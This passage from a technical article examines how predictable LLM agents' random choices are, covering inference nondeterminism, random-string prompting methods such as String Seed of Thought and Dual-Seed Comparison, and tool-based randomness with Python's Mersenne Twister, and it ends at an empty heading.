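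A predictor can also have the wrong version of the model without knowing it. Providers often compress the weights to save memory, and in the table, 4-bit compression alone reduces the match to 92% or 93%. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, with the temperature set to zero. Groq's output was close to that of the uncompressed model, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older template with a different system prompt, so someone with the weights and the user's prompt would still have lacked part of the context.

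### Predicting a text is harder than checking it

These match rates come from checking a text that already exists. The reference copy reads the real text, so even if its token 40 differs from the real one, it computes token 41 from the real token 40. A predictor working in advance has to continue from its own token 40, and if that token is wrong, it computes every later token from the wrong context.

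If a predictor matches each token independently with probability m, it matches n tokens in a row with probability mⁿ. When m is 98%, the probability of matching 100 tokens in a row is about 13%.

| Match rate per token | All of 10 tokens match | All of 100 tokens match | All of 1,000 tokens match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically never |
| 98% | 82% | 13% | practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
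| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The bottom row is roughly what Qwen3-30B-A3B achieved when the reference copy used the same GPU type and software as the original run. The table above rounds this to 1.00, but the standard deviation that Karvonen and colleagues report implies about one mismatch per thousand tokens. A predictor with the same GPU type and software can therefore replay a long text much further than one with a machine that is only similar.

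Real mismatches are not independent, however. Gond and colleagues ran 350 chat requests on Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again on a server that batched them as they arrived, at six per second. Each answer was 512 tokens long. The two versions usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed to the end. If each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, the first mismatch would come after about 50 tokens on average, and a complete match would occur about once in 31,000 attempts. So the 13% in the table is too pessimistic for a predictor with matching hardware. But once two versions had diverged, they almost never realigned, and for most requests the next stretch of matching tokens was near zero in length.

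The noise also varied greatly with the kind of text. In another test, Gond and colleagues divided every answer into blocks and counted the blocks that contained a mismatch. They found 96 across 4,096 chat requests, but 3,351 across the same number of requests based on scientific papers. The answers were about equally long, but the inputs based on papers were more than twenty times longer. Long contexts might therefore make agents harder to replay, but length can't be the whole explanation, because with artificial inputs of 2,048 tokens the count was 724 in one configuration and 4 in another that asked for longer answers.

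Prediction errors compound across tokens only if the agent reasons before it moves. If its reply is a single letter, the predictor has only one token to get right, and the shift in that token's probability makes the prediction wrong a few percent of the time or less.

### Different wording, same choice

An opponent in matching pennies needs to predict only the agent's move, not its reasoning. Two texts can differ in many words and still reach the same answer. The Feynman answers first split where one has "Queens" and the other has "New York City", but Queens is part of New York City, so they don't contradict each other about where he was born.

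Results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that most changes in wording don't change whether the answer is right. They ran four models at a temperature of zero in 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One of the models was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, over 90% of its answers differed in wording somewhere among the 12 configurations in BF16, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. Accuracy over the whole set could hide some problems that went from right to wrong while others went the other way, but it would probably have varied more if most changes in wording had changed the result.

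The same model was much less stable on AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, or nearly three problems, and the length of its answers to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, a non-reasoning model of similar size, the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens. Reasoning models write far longer texts, and Yuan and colleagues found that their two most likely tokens are often nearly tied, so rounding has more chances to change a word and the outputs have more text in which to diverge afterward.

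Whether the move survives depends on how strongly the agent leans towards it. If the reasoning nearly always ends in "heads", a replay that goes astray will nearly always end in "heads" too. An agent that is evenly divided is different. Suppose the replay reaches the decision without a mismatch with probability m, and that otherwise its move is no better than a coin toss. A seed holder that bets on the replayed move is then right with probability

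g = m + (1 − m) / 2

g is about 0.57 when m is 13% and 0.95 when m is 90%. A changed word hurts predictions most when the agent computes its move from the exact text, for instance by counting letters, because one different character can then reverse the result.

The predictor can reduce the effect of numerical errors by replaying the run more than once. Karvonen and colleagues describe a check that adds small random errors to the logits, repeats the draw about 1,000 times and counts how often each token comes out. A predictor with the seed could do something similar with whole runs, by trying a range of plausible batch sizes and predicting the most common move. It doesn't need to know the real batch size if nearly all of them produce the same move.

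### Systems that remove the noise

Operators also want exact replay, for example to find bugs and compare models fairly. The simplest remedy for divergence is to use more precise numbers. In FP32, only 2.2% of the reasoning model's MATH500 answers diverged across the 12 configurations, but Yuan and colleagues say this takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%. Both methods round, so the choice between two nearly tied tokens can still change between runs.

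The kernels that produced 1,000 identical Feynman answers remove the cause of the variation by adding numbers in the same order for every batch size. They are slower because no single order is fastest for every batch size. In a Thinking Machines Lab speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with a basic deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved part of it. vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program, have since added similar modes.

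The slowdown can be much greater on a busy server. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% on large batches. When only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed an exactly reproducible result, all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and total throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74% with vLLM's deterministic mode.

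LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, avoids most of this cost by checking tokens after it generates them. It works as follows:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the normal, fast way.
2. It runs the model over those tokens again in a block of fixed size, so the sums always have the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, and continues from there.

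LLM-42 shows the user only tokens that have passed its check. Exact results are off by default, so the caller has to ask for them in the request. Gond and colleagues tested the system on a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. It produced 911 tokens per second when one request in eleven needed an exact result. When every request needed one, the server had to regenerate up to 11% of its tokens.

CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the standard fast kernels and controls the batch instead. It processes each prompt alone, and when generating tokens it always fills the batch to the same size, 256 in their setup, adding dummy entries when there are too few real requests. It also attaches the random number generator's state to each request, so the agent gets the same draws wherever its request sits in the batch. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than in vLLM's deterministic mode. However, the padding wastes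 computation on a quiet server, and with a single active request CoRun was slower than vLLM's mode when the batch size exceeded 64. It suits large offline jobs better than an agent playing a live opponent.

In a small test of exactness, Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first individually and then in a batch of 32, with at most 8 tokens of output. Eight matching tokens are weak evidence, because a noisy server that matched each token 98% of the time would still match all eight 85% of the time. The probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly, which is stronger evidence because rounding differences should have been visible there even when the token stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues also argue mathematically that the method must work if the kernels behave as described.

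All of this holds only if the rest of the system stays the same. The CoRun guarantee requires the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs. A predictor who runs the same deterministic software on a different type of GPU still faces rounding differences. But these details are not secret the way a seed is, and anyone who learns them can usually rent matching equipment.

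*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service designed to let other people replay a run exactly. Every request specifies the software package, the GPU type, the driver version, the decoding settings and the seed. The operator publishes an encrypted record of the request and the answer. If somebody disputes the result, a committee runs the request again inside protected hardware and compares the two answers byte by byte. If they don't match, the operator loses a deposit. Alves and colleagues suggest trading bots as one use. The committee sees the seed only after the bot has acted, so it can't profit from a prediction. But the client that wrote the request has the prompt, the seed and a complete description of the machine before the operator starts, so it could compute the bot's decision first.

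### Whether an agent can rely on serving noise

An agent that needs to be unpredictable shouldn't rely on serving noise. When the agent makes a 50:50 choice with a single token, a predictor with the seed and a good copy of Llama is wrong about one time in fifty, whereas independent randomness would make it wrong half the time. Long reasoning before an evenly balanced choice makes the choice much harder to predict, but how much harder depends on the hardware, the text and the traffic, and the agent controls only the text.

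The agent also can't tell when the noise is gone. An operator can switch on a deterministic mode without changing anything in the context. Even without such a mode, a server with no other users may process each request alone, so the batch size is always one and a predictor can reproduce it. An opponent who uses the same service might be able to influence the batch size by sending its own requests.

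When the temperature is above zero, serving noise adds almost nothing to the uncertainty of a predictor that holds the weights, because the sampler's draw contributes far more. At a temperature of zero, serving noise is the only thing that predictor lacks. It was enough to produce 80 different answers to a prompt about Feynman, but at the token where the answers first diverged, 992 runs took one option and 8 took the other.

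## Random choices worked out in the chain of thought

An agent that can't set its temperature or seed can still try to work out a random choice in its chain of thought. It might compute the choice from something already in the prompt, such as the task name, or it might first write a string of random-looking characters and compute the choice from those. The arithmetic can be the same in both cases, but a predictor with the model's weights already has the task name when it makes its prediction, while the string doesn't exist until the sampler picks its characters.

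### Computing the choice from the prompt

Suppose an agent is playing matching pennies and its prompt names the task "invoice-7". Computers store every character as a number, its character code. In the standard ASCII table "i" is 105 and "7" is 55. The agent adds up the codes and plays heads if the total is even and tails if it is odd:

105 + 110 + 118 + 111 + 105 + 99 + 101 + 45 + 55 = 849

The total is odd, so the agent plays tails. No step depends on chance. If the agent always follows this rule, anyone who knows the rule and the task name can do the same sum and correctly predict its move at any temperature. Fifty copies of the agent given the same prompt would all play tails.

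The next tasks, "invoice-8" and "invoice-9", give 850 and 851, so the agent mostly alternates between heads and tails as the task numbers go up. Even an outside observer may notice this pattern. An opponent who can name the task can choose the agent's move.

The method therefore hides the choice only from someone who lacks the detail, and some details are much easier to guess than others. If the prompt contains the time 2026-10-07 14:32:05, the codes add up to an odd number, and one second later they would add up to an even one. Within any minute, 30 of the seconds give an odd sum and 30 give an even one, so an opponent who knows the time only to the minute can do no better than guess. But in a live game the opponent often sends the message that the agent is replying to, so it may know the second or even choose it. If the prompt gives only the date, the opponent already knows the detail.

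A request identifier of 16 random hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) is much better. Eight of the sixteen possible digits have odd codes and eight have even ones, so the sum of the codes is equally likely to be odd or even to anyone who hasn't seen the identifier. An opponent also can't improve its chances by timing its message. A weights holder still wins every round, because it has the context, which includes the identifier. The randomness comes from the program that made the identifier, so it raises the same questions as a random number returned by a tool. Each identifier also yields only one parity, so an agent that reuses it for a whole session reveals its choices for all later rounds in the first round.

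Random text in the prompt can affect a model's answers even to factual questions. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) put strings such as "askfjiwubrc" into requests like "Name 10 Olympic sports". The mean entropy of the answers from Google's Gemma 3 rose from 3.85 to 4.16.

In practice a model won't follow one rule perfectly. Depending on which tokens the sampler picks, it may add up the codes in one run and count the vowels in the next, or make mistakes in the addition. If the model reaches the wrong parity in 10% of runs, a weights holder that does the sum correctly is right 90% of the time and gains 0.8 per round. It could also run the model on the same prompt many times and bet on the most common answer, which would account for mistakes the model makes consistently. A seed holder can reproduce the mistakes too.

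The rate of such errors varies widely between models. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on comparing the character codes of two 16-character strings position by position. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the whole comparison right in more than 97% of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 69% to 84% depending on the task, and MiniMax-M2.5 in 6% to 24%.

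### Writing a random string first

The best-known way of using a self-written string comes from *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), a paper from the company Sakana AI. Misaki and Akiba prompt the model to begin by writing a "unique and complex random string" with no obvious pattern. The model must then reason about the request, make every random decision from the string, use all of the string's content, and give an answer. The prompt doesn't include a method for turning the string into a choice. A separate message lists the options and their probabilities.

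They used another model to classify 1,200 of the responses from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and found two main methods. When all the options were equally likely, it mostly added up the character codes and took the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For a fair coin it once wrote

7fG2#kL9!pY4@zR6%vD1*sN0&qX5$wT8

and counted the characters with odd codes. There are 13, so the sum is odd, and the model answered "tails".

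For unequal probabilities it often used a rolling hash, a running total in which the order of the characters matters as well. In one example the model had to say "heads" 30% of the time. It wrote a 31-character string beginning "8sD" and, for each character, multiplied the total so far by 256, added the character's code and kept the last two digits:

- "8" has code 56, so the total is 56.
- "s" has code 115, and 56 × 256 + 115 = 14,451, which leaves 51.
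- "D" has code 68, and 51 × 256 + 68 = 13,124, which leaves 24.

After 31 characters, the total was 29. The model had assigned totals of 0–29 to heads and 30–99 to tails, so it answered "heads". A check of all 31 steps found no mistakes.

However, 256 is a poor choice of multiplier because it is a multiple of 4, so the remainder when the final total is divided by 4 depends only on the last character. In this example, that moves the chance of heads to 28% or 32%, which hardly matters. But if the model used the same hash for a fair coin and kept only the parity, the last character alone would decide the toss. An odd multiplier such as 31 avoids the problem.

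Misaki and Akiba stress that the model has to write out these steps. Otherwise, a reasoning model may make up a derivation without ever using the string.

### How close the choices come to the target

Misaki and Akiba tested five models on five tasks: a fair coin, a 30:70 coin, rock-paper-scissors with equal chances, rock-paper-scissors at 10:20:70, and nine words of which one had a 36% chance and the others 8% each. For each task they collected ten batches of 100 answers. The comparison prompt also asked the model to reason before answering, so the main difference was the string. (Reasoning isn't what spoils unaided choices: *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) switched it off, and Qwen3-8B then picked 42 every time.)

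They scored each batch by its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target. If P is the observed distribution, Q the target and M the average of the two,

JS = ½ Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q / M)

A perfect match scores 0. Even a real random generator rarely scores 0, because 100 fair tosses seldom split exactly 50:50, so a standard pseudorandom generator was run for comparison. The table gives the mean scores in thousandths, first without the string and then with it.

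| Model | Fair coin | 30:70 coin | Three equal options | 10:20:70 | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.97 → 2.91 | 111.45 → 3.54 | 136.03 → 15.33 | 117.28 → 15.65 | 297.33 → 44.90 |
| GPT-4o | 15.56 → 4.41 | 117.28 → 9.59 | 60.55 → 7.09 | 113.06 → 9.75 | 290.25 → 34.15 |
| o4-mini-high | 3.30 → 0.94 | 86.12 → 13.13 | 67.14 → 10.34 | 115.53 → 17.35 | 61.60 → 18.67 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.43 → 3.39 | 109.51 → 2.47 | 104.64 → 1.82 | 108.73 → 1.30 | 260.59 → 11.48 |
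| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.09 → 3.03 | 69.58 → 1.51 | 106.30 → 4.98 | 49.53 → 4.30 | 138.21 → 18.06 |
| Real generator | 1.85 | 1.93 | 3.36 | 2.85 | 13.72 |

GPT-4o scored 117.28 on the 30:70 coin, with no variation between batches, which is exactly the score of a player who says "tails" every time. It had apparently treated "70% tails" as an instruction to choose tails. A predictor with the model's weights would have been right in every round, rather than in the 70% possible if GPT-4o had followed the instruction.

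On the fair coin, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 36.09 without the string to 3.03 with it, compared with 1.85 for the generator. That means its batches were on average 25 percentage points away from 50:50 without the string and 6.3 points away with it. The generator's were 4.9 points away through chance alone. DeepSeek-R1 could still have a small bias, since a coin that was off by two or three points would be hard to tell from a fair one in 1,000 tosses. In matching pennies, someone who holds the weights could use a three-point bias to win an average of 0.06 of the stake per round.

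Only QwQ-32B's score on the fair coin got worse. Misaki and Akiba examined 1,000 of its answers and found that 947 of the strings began with "7". This would have done no harm if the model had always used the rest of the string, but in 50 answers it used only the first character. In 45 of those, that character was "7", whose character code is odd, and the model answered tails 43 times and heads twice.

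Small models often can't carry out the method. Qwen3-1.7B's fair-coin score worsened from about 21 to 107 when it used the string. DeepSeek-R1 also became less accurate when its strings were too long. On the nine-way choice, its score improved from 138 with 8 characters to 19 with 24, then worsened to 52 with about 140. Misaki and Akiba attribute the decline to mistakes in longer sums.

### Rock-paper-scissors and supplied strings

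A game is a more direct test of predictability. Misaki and Akiba played the model against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs from Kaggle, a site for programming competitions. Each match had 100 rounds, with a point for a win and a point off for a loss. With the string, the model's average score was close to zero, the expected score for perfectly random play. When it was prompted to vary its moves without mention of a string, it lost points, and when it was free to play as it liked, it lost consistently.

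The programs had the full history of the match, but the model chose each move without it, so its moves were independent draws from a single distribution. Programs built to detect sequences could therefore exploit only a move that came up too often. The result is good evidence that the string removed most of that imbalance. All ten opponents were outside observers without the weights or the seed, so the match does not measure how much a predictor with either could have won.

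Misaki and Akiba also tried supplying the random string themselves. With a new string in each prompt, DeepSeek-R1 chose more evenly than with no string, so it can evidently use a random string to make choices whether or not it wrote the string. Its own strings still worked better when the target probabilities were unequal. Misaki and Akiba suggest that this is because the model writes strings of a length and type it can handle easily. Supplied strings worked almost as well as the model's own on open-ended requests, such as naming a horse. Of eight answers to the same request, an average of 4.7 were distinct with no string, 6.0 with a supplied string and 6.2 with the model's own. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which includes a seed and forbids the model to write another.

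How predictable the choice is depends heavily on who writes the string. A supplied string is part of the context, so a predictor with the model's weights has it before the model begins and can work out the choice. If the model writes the string, the same predictor knows only how likely each string is if it must commit before the reply starts. If it can wait and read the string as it appears, it can work out the choice just as it could from a supplied string, and finish before the agent does.

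A predictor that has the seed can compute the string in advance. But it must reproduce every character, and replay errors build up over a long text, so they are a bigger problem here than when the agent answers with a single token. If someone leaves a fixed seed in place by mistake, the agent generates the same string, and so makes the same move, every round.

### Why adding up the characters removes bias

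The strings are far from uniform. After its first character, the string DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the fair coin repeats the same order to the end: lower-case letter, capital letter, digit, symbol. The string for the 30:70 coin settles into this order after four characters. The coin still comes out nearly fair because adding up many biased characters cancels most of the bias.

Suppose each character has an odd code with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The sum of two characters is even if both are odd (0.81) or both are even (0.01), so it is even 82% of the time. That is already closer to 50% than 90% was. In general, after n characters

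probability of an even sum = ½ + ½ · (−0.8)ⁿ

| Characters | Probability of an even sum | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40 points |
| 2 | 82% | 32 points |
| 4 | 70.5% | 20.5 points |
| 8 | 58.4% | 8.4 points |
| 16 | 51.4% | 1.4 points |
| 32 | 50.04% | 0.04 points |

Each extra character multiplies the remaining bias by 0.8. With 16 characters, someone who has the weights and bets on the more likely side is right 51.4% of the time and gains an average of 0.028 of the stake per round, compared with 0.8 if the agent had used one character. A single fair character would make the sum fair, however biased the others were. A character that never varies, such as a "7" at the start of every string, doesn't change the bias.

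All this assumes that the characters are independent. If a model wrote eight characters and then repeated them, the sum would always be even. A more realistic danger is that the model writes the same complete string many times. Guo and colleagues saw Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly start strings with "K7mP9xQ2".

The security firm Irregular asked the latest GPT, Claude and Gemini models to generate passwords, and rated all the passwords weak in *Vibe Password Generation*. TechSpot reports that 50 passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 contained only 30 different ones, and that 18 of the duplicates were the same string. Suppose an agent wrote one favourite string in 18 of 50 rounds and a string with unpredictable parity in the rest. Someone with the model's weights could always guess the favourite's parity and be right 68% of the time: in the 36% of rounds that used the favourite, and in half of the others.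 Doing arithmetic on the string would not help the agent, because the same string always gives the same result.

According to SC Media's *AI-generated passwords pose security risks due to predictable patterns*, Irregular estimated the entropy of the models' passwords at 20 to 27 bits, compared with 98 to 120 bits for truly random ones. Even 20 bits is far more than the one bit a coin toss needs, but a string that turns up 36% of the time limits the min-entropy to about 1.5 bits, whatever the average over all strings.

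### What the theorems assume

Misaki and Akiba prove a version of the bias calculation for any number of options. For a sum with independent characters and a prime number of options M, the distance between the agent's choices and a uniform distribution is at most

½ · √(M − 1) · (2d₁) · (2d₂) · … · (2dₙ)

where dᵢ is how far the i-th character's remainder, after dividing by M, is from uniform. The measure is total variation distance, which for two options is just the distance from 50%. In the 90:10 example every d is 0.4 and M is 2, so 16 characters give ½ · 0.8¹⁶, the same 1.4 points as in the table. The bound shrinks with length as long as most of the characters have a d below one half.

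Their other theorem allows the characters to depend on each other, which is more realistic because a model picks each character after reading the ones before it. The theorem requires that, whatever has come before, every character in the alphabet still has at least some minimum probability δ of coming next. For an alphabet of A characters this means

δ ≤ P(next character | all earlier characters) ≤ 1 − (A − 1)δ

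If the agent then reduces the string with a hash function picked at random from a suitable family, the average distance from uniform is at most

½ · √M · cⁿᐟ², where c = (1 − (A − 1)δ)² + (A − 1)δ²

The predictor may know which function the agent uses, provided that the function was chosen independently of the string. The quantity c is an upper limit on the probability that two independent draws of the next character agree. With two possible characters and δ = 0.1, c is 0.82, and the bound for 16 characters and two options is about 14 points. That is ten times the true figure in the independent case, because the bound also allows for dependence. Misaki and Akiba add a term to both bounds for chance variation in a finite number of trials. This variation affects how even a record looks but doesn't help a predictor guess the next choice.

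To see whether real strings meet the condition, they analysed 5,000 from DeepSeek-R1, with an average length of 45 characters and an alphabet of 167. After some characters, the least likely next character appeared only about a tenth as often as it would if all characters were equally likely. This makes δ about 0.0006, which would put the bound for a fair coin at about 0.6 of a point. However, the theorem needs the minimum to hold given everything written so far, and they looked at only one preceding character at a time because longer contexts would have left too few examples. A model that has just written "K7mP9xQ" may be almost certain to write "2" next, and a table of adjacent pairs wouldn't show it. They also found very little dependence between the parities of characters one, two and three places apart, but that test can't detect whether the model repeats a whole string either.

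Top-p and top-k filters can also violate the condition, because δ is zero if they remove any character. The agent's choice may still be nearly fair, but this theorem no longer guarantees it.

The condition fails for a seed holder. The theorem's probabilities are those of someone who doesn't know the draws. Apart from serving noise, a seed holder knows which character comes next, so that character has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. Then δ is 0 and c is 1, so a longer string doesn't shrink the bound. For two options, the bound stays at 0.71, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 0.5.

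### Long reasoning at temperature zero

Misaki and Akiba also claim that models can produce "intricate, high-entropy strings through their internal reasoning process alone", without any randomness in the sampler. If these strings were high-entropy even to a predictor, an agent could be unpredictable at a temperature of zero.

The evidence comes from an experiment on s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. At a temperature of zero, the model wrote 100 strings in sequence, with the earlier strings included in each new prompt. The experiment controlled how many tokens the model spent thinking before each string. The strings were then joined and measured for complexity using a count of distinct patterns (Lempel–Ziv complexity) and the compression program zlib. The more the model thought, the more complex its strings became and the less they compressed.

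Compression of this kind depends on repeated stretches of text, but a sequence with very few of them can still be easy to reproduce. For example, zlib can't exploit any pattern in the digits of π, yet a short program can print as many as anyone wants. A model at temperature zero is also such a program. Anyone with the weights and the prompt can generate the same 100 strings, except where serving noise changes a token, so each string has close to zero bits of entropy for a weights holder. The strings differed because each prompt contained a different list of earlier strings. If the experimenters had sent the first prompt twice, they should normally have received the same string both times.

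The zlib measurement, like the statistical tests for random number generators, is relevant to an outside observer, who has only the record and may look for the same kind of repetition that zlib finds.

In a separate experiment, the same model produced whole numbers from 0 to 127, and 1,000 answers were spread much more evenly when it thought for longer. This is expected with the sampler switched on, because longer reasoning contains more sampled tokens, so two runs have more chances to diverge before the model writes its string.

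### Comparing two strings

String Seed of Thought did less well on numbers from a continuous range. When Misaki and Akiba asked DeepSeek-R1 for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the string reduced the error by only 15%. In August 2026 Guo and colleagues proposed Dual-Seed Comparison, a method aimed at this case.

The first step was to measure how biased the strings are. Six models wrote 1,000 strings of 16 characters each, choosing from the 95 printable ASCII characters. None came close to using the characters equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94 of the 95 at least once, Claude Opus 4.6 used 68 and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29.

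Their method lets two such strings cancel out each other's habits:

1. The model writes two 16-character strings and shuffles the characters of each.
2. It compares them position by position and writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise.
3. It reads the 16 digits as a binary number and divides by 65,536, which gives a number u between 0 and 1.
4. It converts u into a draw from whatever distribution the request specifies.

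With four characters instead of 16, comparing "k7#P" with "Q2zm" gives 1, 1, 0, 0. As a binary number that is 12, and 12/16 is 0.75.

The comparison works because of symmetry. If both characters are independent draws from the same distribution, however lopsided, the first is as likely to beat the second as the second is to beat the first. The only bias comes from ties, which count as 0. If γ is the probability of a tie,

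probability of a 1 = (1 − γ) / 2

If the characters are chosen uniformly, γ is 1/95 and the probability of a one is 49.5%. Guo and colleagues estimated γ at about 2% from the characters the models actually wrote, which should give a probability of 49%. The measured share of ones was between 48.5% and 49.4%.

The study tested five models on five distributions, with 1,000 trials for each combination at a temperature of 1. The main score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap, over all values, between the share of results below a value and the expected share. A perfect generator scores below 0.096 in 95% of batches of 200 results. These are the scores for numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

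| Model | Asked directly | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.303 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.089 |

Across all five distributions, using two strings gave the best score in 24 of 25 cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single-string method, because its string was limited to 16 characters, although DeepSeek-R1 had done best with 24. The single-string method was also designed mainly for picking from a list of options.

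Mistakes in the arithmetic had little effect. MiniMax-M2.5 got most of its comparisons wrong, but its numbers were nearly as well spread as if it had calculated correctly from the digits it wrote down. The bigger problem was that the strings weren't random enough. In Claude Opus 4.6's original strings, 53% of the four-character openings were repeats. When Guo and colleagues computed the results by program from those unshuffled strings, the score was 0.342. It fell to 0.137 when the model shuffled the strings, and to 0.055 with strings from a proper random generator.

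The openings matter so much because the first binary digit has as much weight as all the others combined. An agent that plays heads when u is below 0.5 plays heads whenever the first digit is 0, so the other fifteen comparisons don't affect the choice. For a two-way choice, it would do better to use the parity of the sum of all 16 digits, which would shrink any remaining bias as a sum of character codes does.

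In another test, Qwen3.5-9B wrote multiple-choice questions and had to place the correct answer at A, B, C or D with equal probability. The method used two of the 16 digits to choose the position, without the shuffle. When asked directly, the model chose C 64% of the time. With one string it chose C 38% of the time, and with two strings it chose each letter between 24% and 26% of the time. Someone with the weights who always bet on the most likely letter would therefore have been right about 64%, 38% and 26% of the time, respectively. The lowest rate an agent can hold such a predictor to is 25%.

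Guo and colleagues warn against using their method where security or money is at stake, because someone with enough access to the system or knowledge of the prompt can predict the strings. At a temperature of 1, predicting them exactly also requires the seed. In the multiple-choice test, someone with only the weights and the prompt would have made about one extra correct guess in a hundred.

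## Random numbers from tools and who can see them

A tool can give an agent a number that nobody could compute from the model, the context or the sampler's seed. Foster found that models' choices missed the stated odds by about 16 to 19 percentage points on average without such a tool, and by about 1 to 3 with one. How well the tool hides a choice depends on how it produces the number and on who can read the number before the agent acts.

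### One tool call, step by step

Suppose an agent playing matching pennies asks a tool for a number between 0 and 1.

1. The model writes the request. Its own tokens determine whether it asks at all, so a seed holder can usually predict this step.
2. A program draws the number, say 0.37. Someone with a copy of the program's internal state may be able to compute the number in advance, and someone who controls the program can choose it.
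3. The agent's software copies the result into the context and often into a log. Whoever runs that software can read the number or replace it.
4. The model applies a rule, such as "below 0.5 means heads", and names its move.

The last step, turning the random number into a choice, adds very little uncertainty. When *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* gave models a number and asked them to pick from a list, the models used a fixed procedure. In one example, Qwen3-32B received 0.6394267984578837 and had to choose one of seven colours with equal probability. It divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found the number in the fifth, and answered "purple", the fifth colour. Anyone who could read the prompt could have predicted the answer without the model's weights.

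Different models also seem to use the same procedure. Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all got exactly the same score on a test of how evenly they picked digits from 0 to 9, most likely because they received the same numbers and turned them into the same digits. The two smaller models in the family failed the test.

Someone who has the model's weights and sees the random number can run the model from that point to predict its choice, instead of guessing the rule it uses to turn the number into a choice. Some uncertainty remains if that rule varies between runs. If an operator writes the rule into the prompt, the choice is easier to check afterwards, but this also removes the remaining uncertainty for anyone who sees the number in time.

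The model can also interfere with the draw. Foster told the model in the prompt that its final answer counted, whatever the tool returned. With four draws allowed, a model could favor heads by drawing until it got a number below 0.5, which would work 15 times out of 16. When Foster prescribed the odds, the models matched them too closely to have done this often, though matching the overall odds doesn't prove that they followed every draw. In the game, several models often didn't request a number at all.

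### Python's random module

The simplest tool is a line of Python that calls the random module, which uses the Mersenne Twister. This pseudorandom generator was designed for simulations, and Python's documentation warns against using it for security. If nobody supplies a seed, Python takes one from the operating system, or from the clock if the system has no source of randomness. An outside observer who has seen only a few numbers from a well-seeded generator can't predict the next one.

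The Mersenne Twister's state is a list of 624 32-bit numbers. The generator produces each output by scrambling one of these numbers in a way that is easy to undo, so an observer who sees 624 full outputs in a row can recover the entire state. The observer can then compute every later output and run the generator backwards to recover the earlier ones.

An opponent in matching pennies sees much less than the full number. If the agent plays heads whenever the number is below 0.5, each move reveals one bit. The state contains 19,937 bits that matter, and each revealed bit gives one simple equation in them, so the opponent needs about 20,000 moves in a row to recover the state, and few games last that long. But an opponent who can call the same tool could collect full numbers and recover the state within a few hundred calls, provided it can account for any draws other users make in between.

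An opponent who knows the seed doesn't need to do this work. The number in the colour example, 0.6394267984578837, is the first one Python returns after random.seed(42), and another example in the same paper uses the second, 0.025010755222666936. This was harmless in the experiment, which tested only whether models could convert the numbers. In a game, an opponent who recognised the first number could have predicted the second.

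The model often writes the tool's code, and if it writes random.seed(42), the call adds no randomness because that seed determines the result. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* found that models asked to invent a seed favour certain values. A weights holder can guess the move that follows from the most likely seed, as it could with a favourite string, and a seed holder can reproduce whichever seed the model writes.

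In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Google's Gemini models could write and run code, and they usually called random.randint() without setting a seed. This should have been the better choice, since Python would then have taken a seed from the operating system. But the sandbox, the isolated environment that ran the code, kept returning the same results. The paper suggests that something in the environment had fixed the seed. Nothing in the model's code showed this, so an agent could not have found the problem by checking its own code.

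Telling the models to seed the generator from something that changes, such as the current time, helped. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed the instruction and then sampled correctly, while Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the seeding line. Runs that started at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. Anyone who knows roughly when the code ran can also easily search the possible clock seeds.

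The paper proposes a tool that keeps its state between calls, so that each call continues the sequence. This would stop the repetition, but if the tool is a Mersenne Twister, someone who copies its state once can predict its outputs until somebody reseeds it.

Some models can run a simple random number generator without any tool. Given the program and a seed in the prompt, Qwen3-8B produced the correct digit 97.5% of the time, compared with 21.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. The numbers were well spread because the experimenters supplied a different seed each time. As with a supplied string, someone who has the model's weights can read the seed in the context and compute every number.

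### Randomness from the operating system

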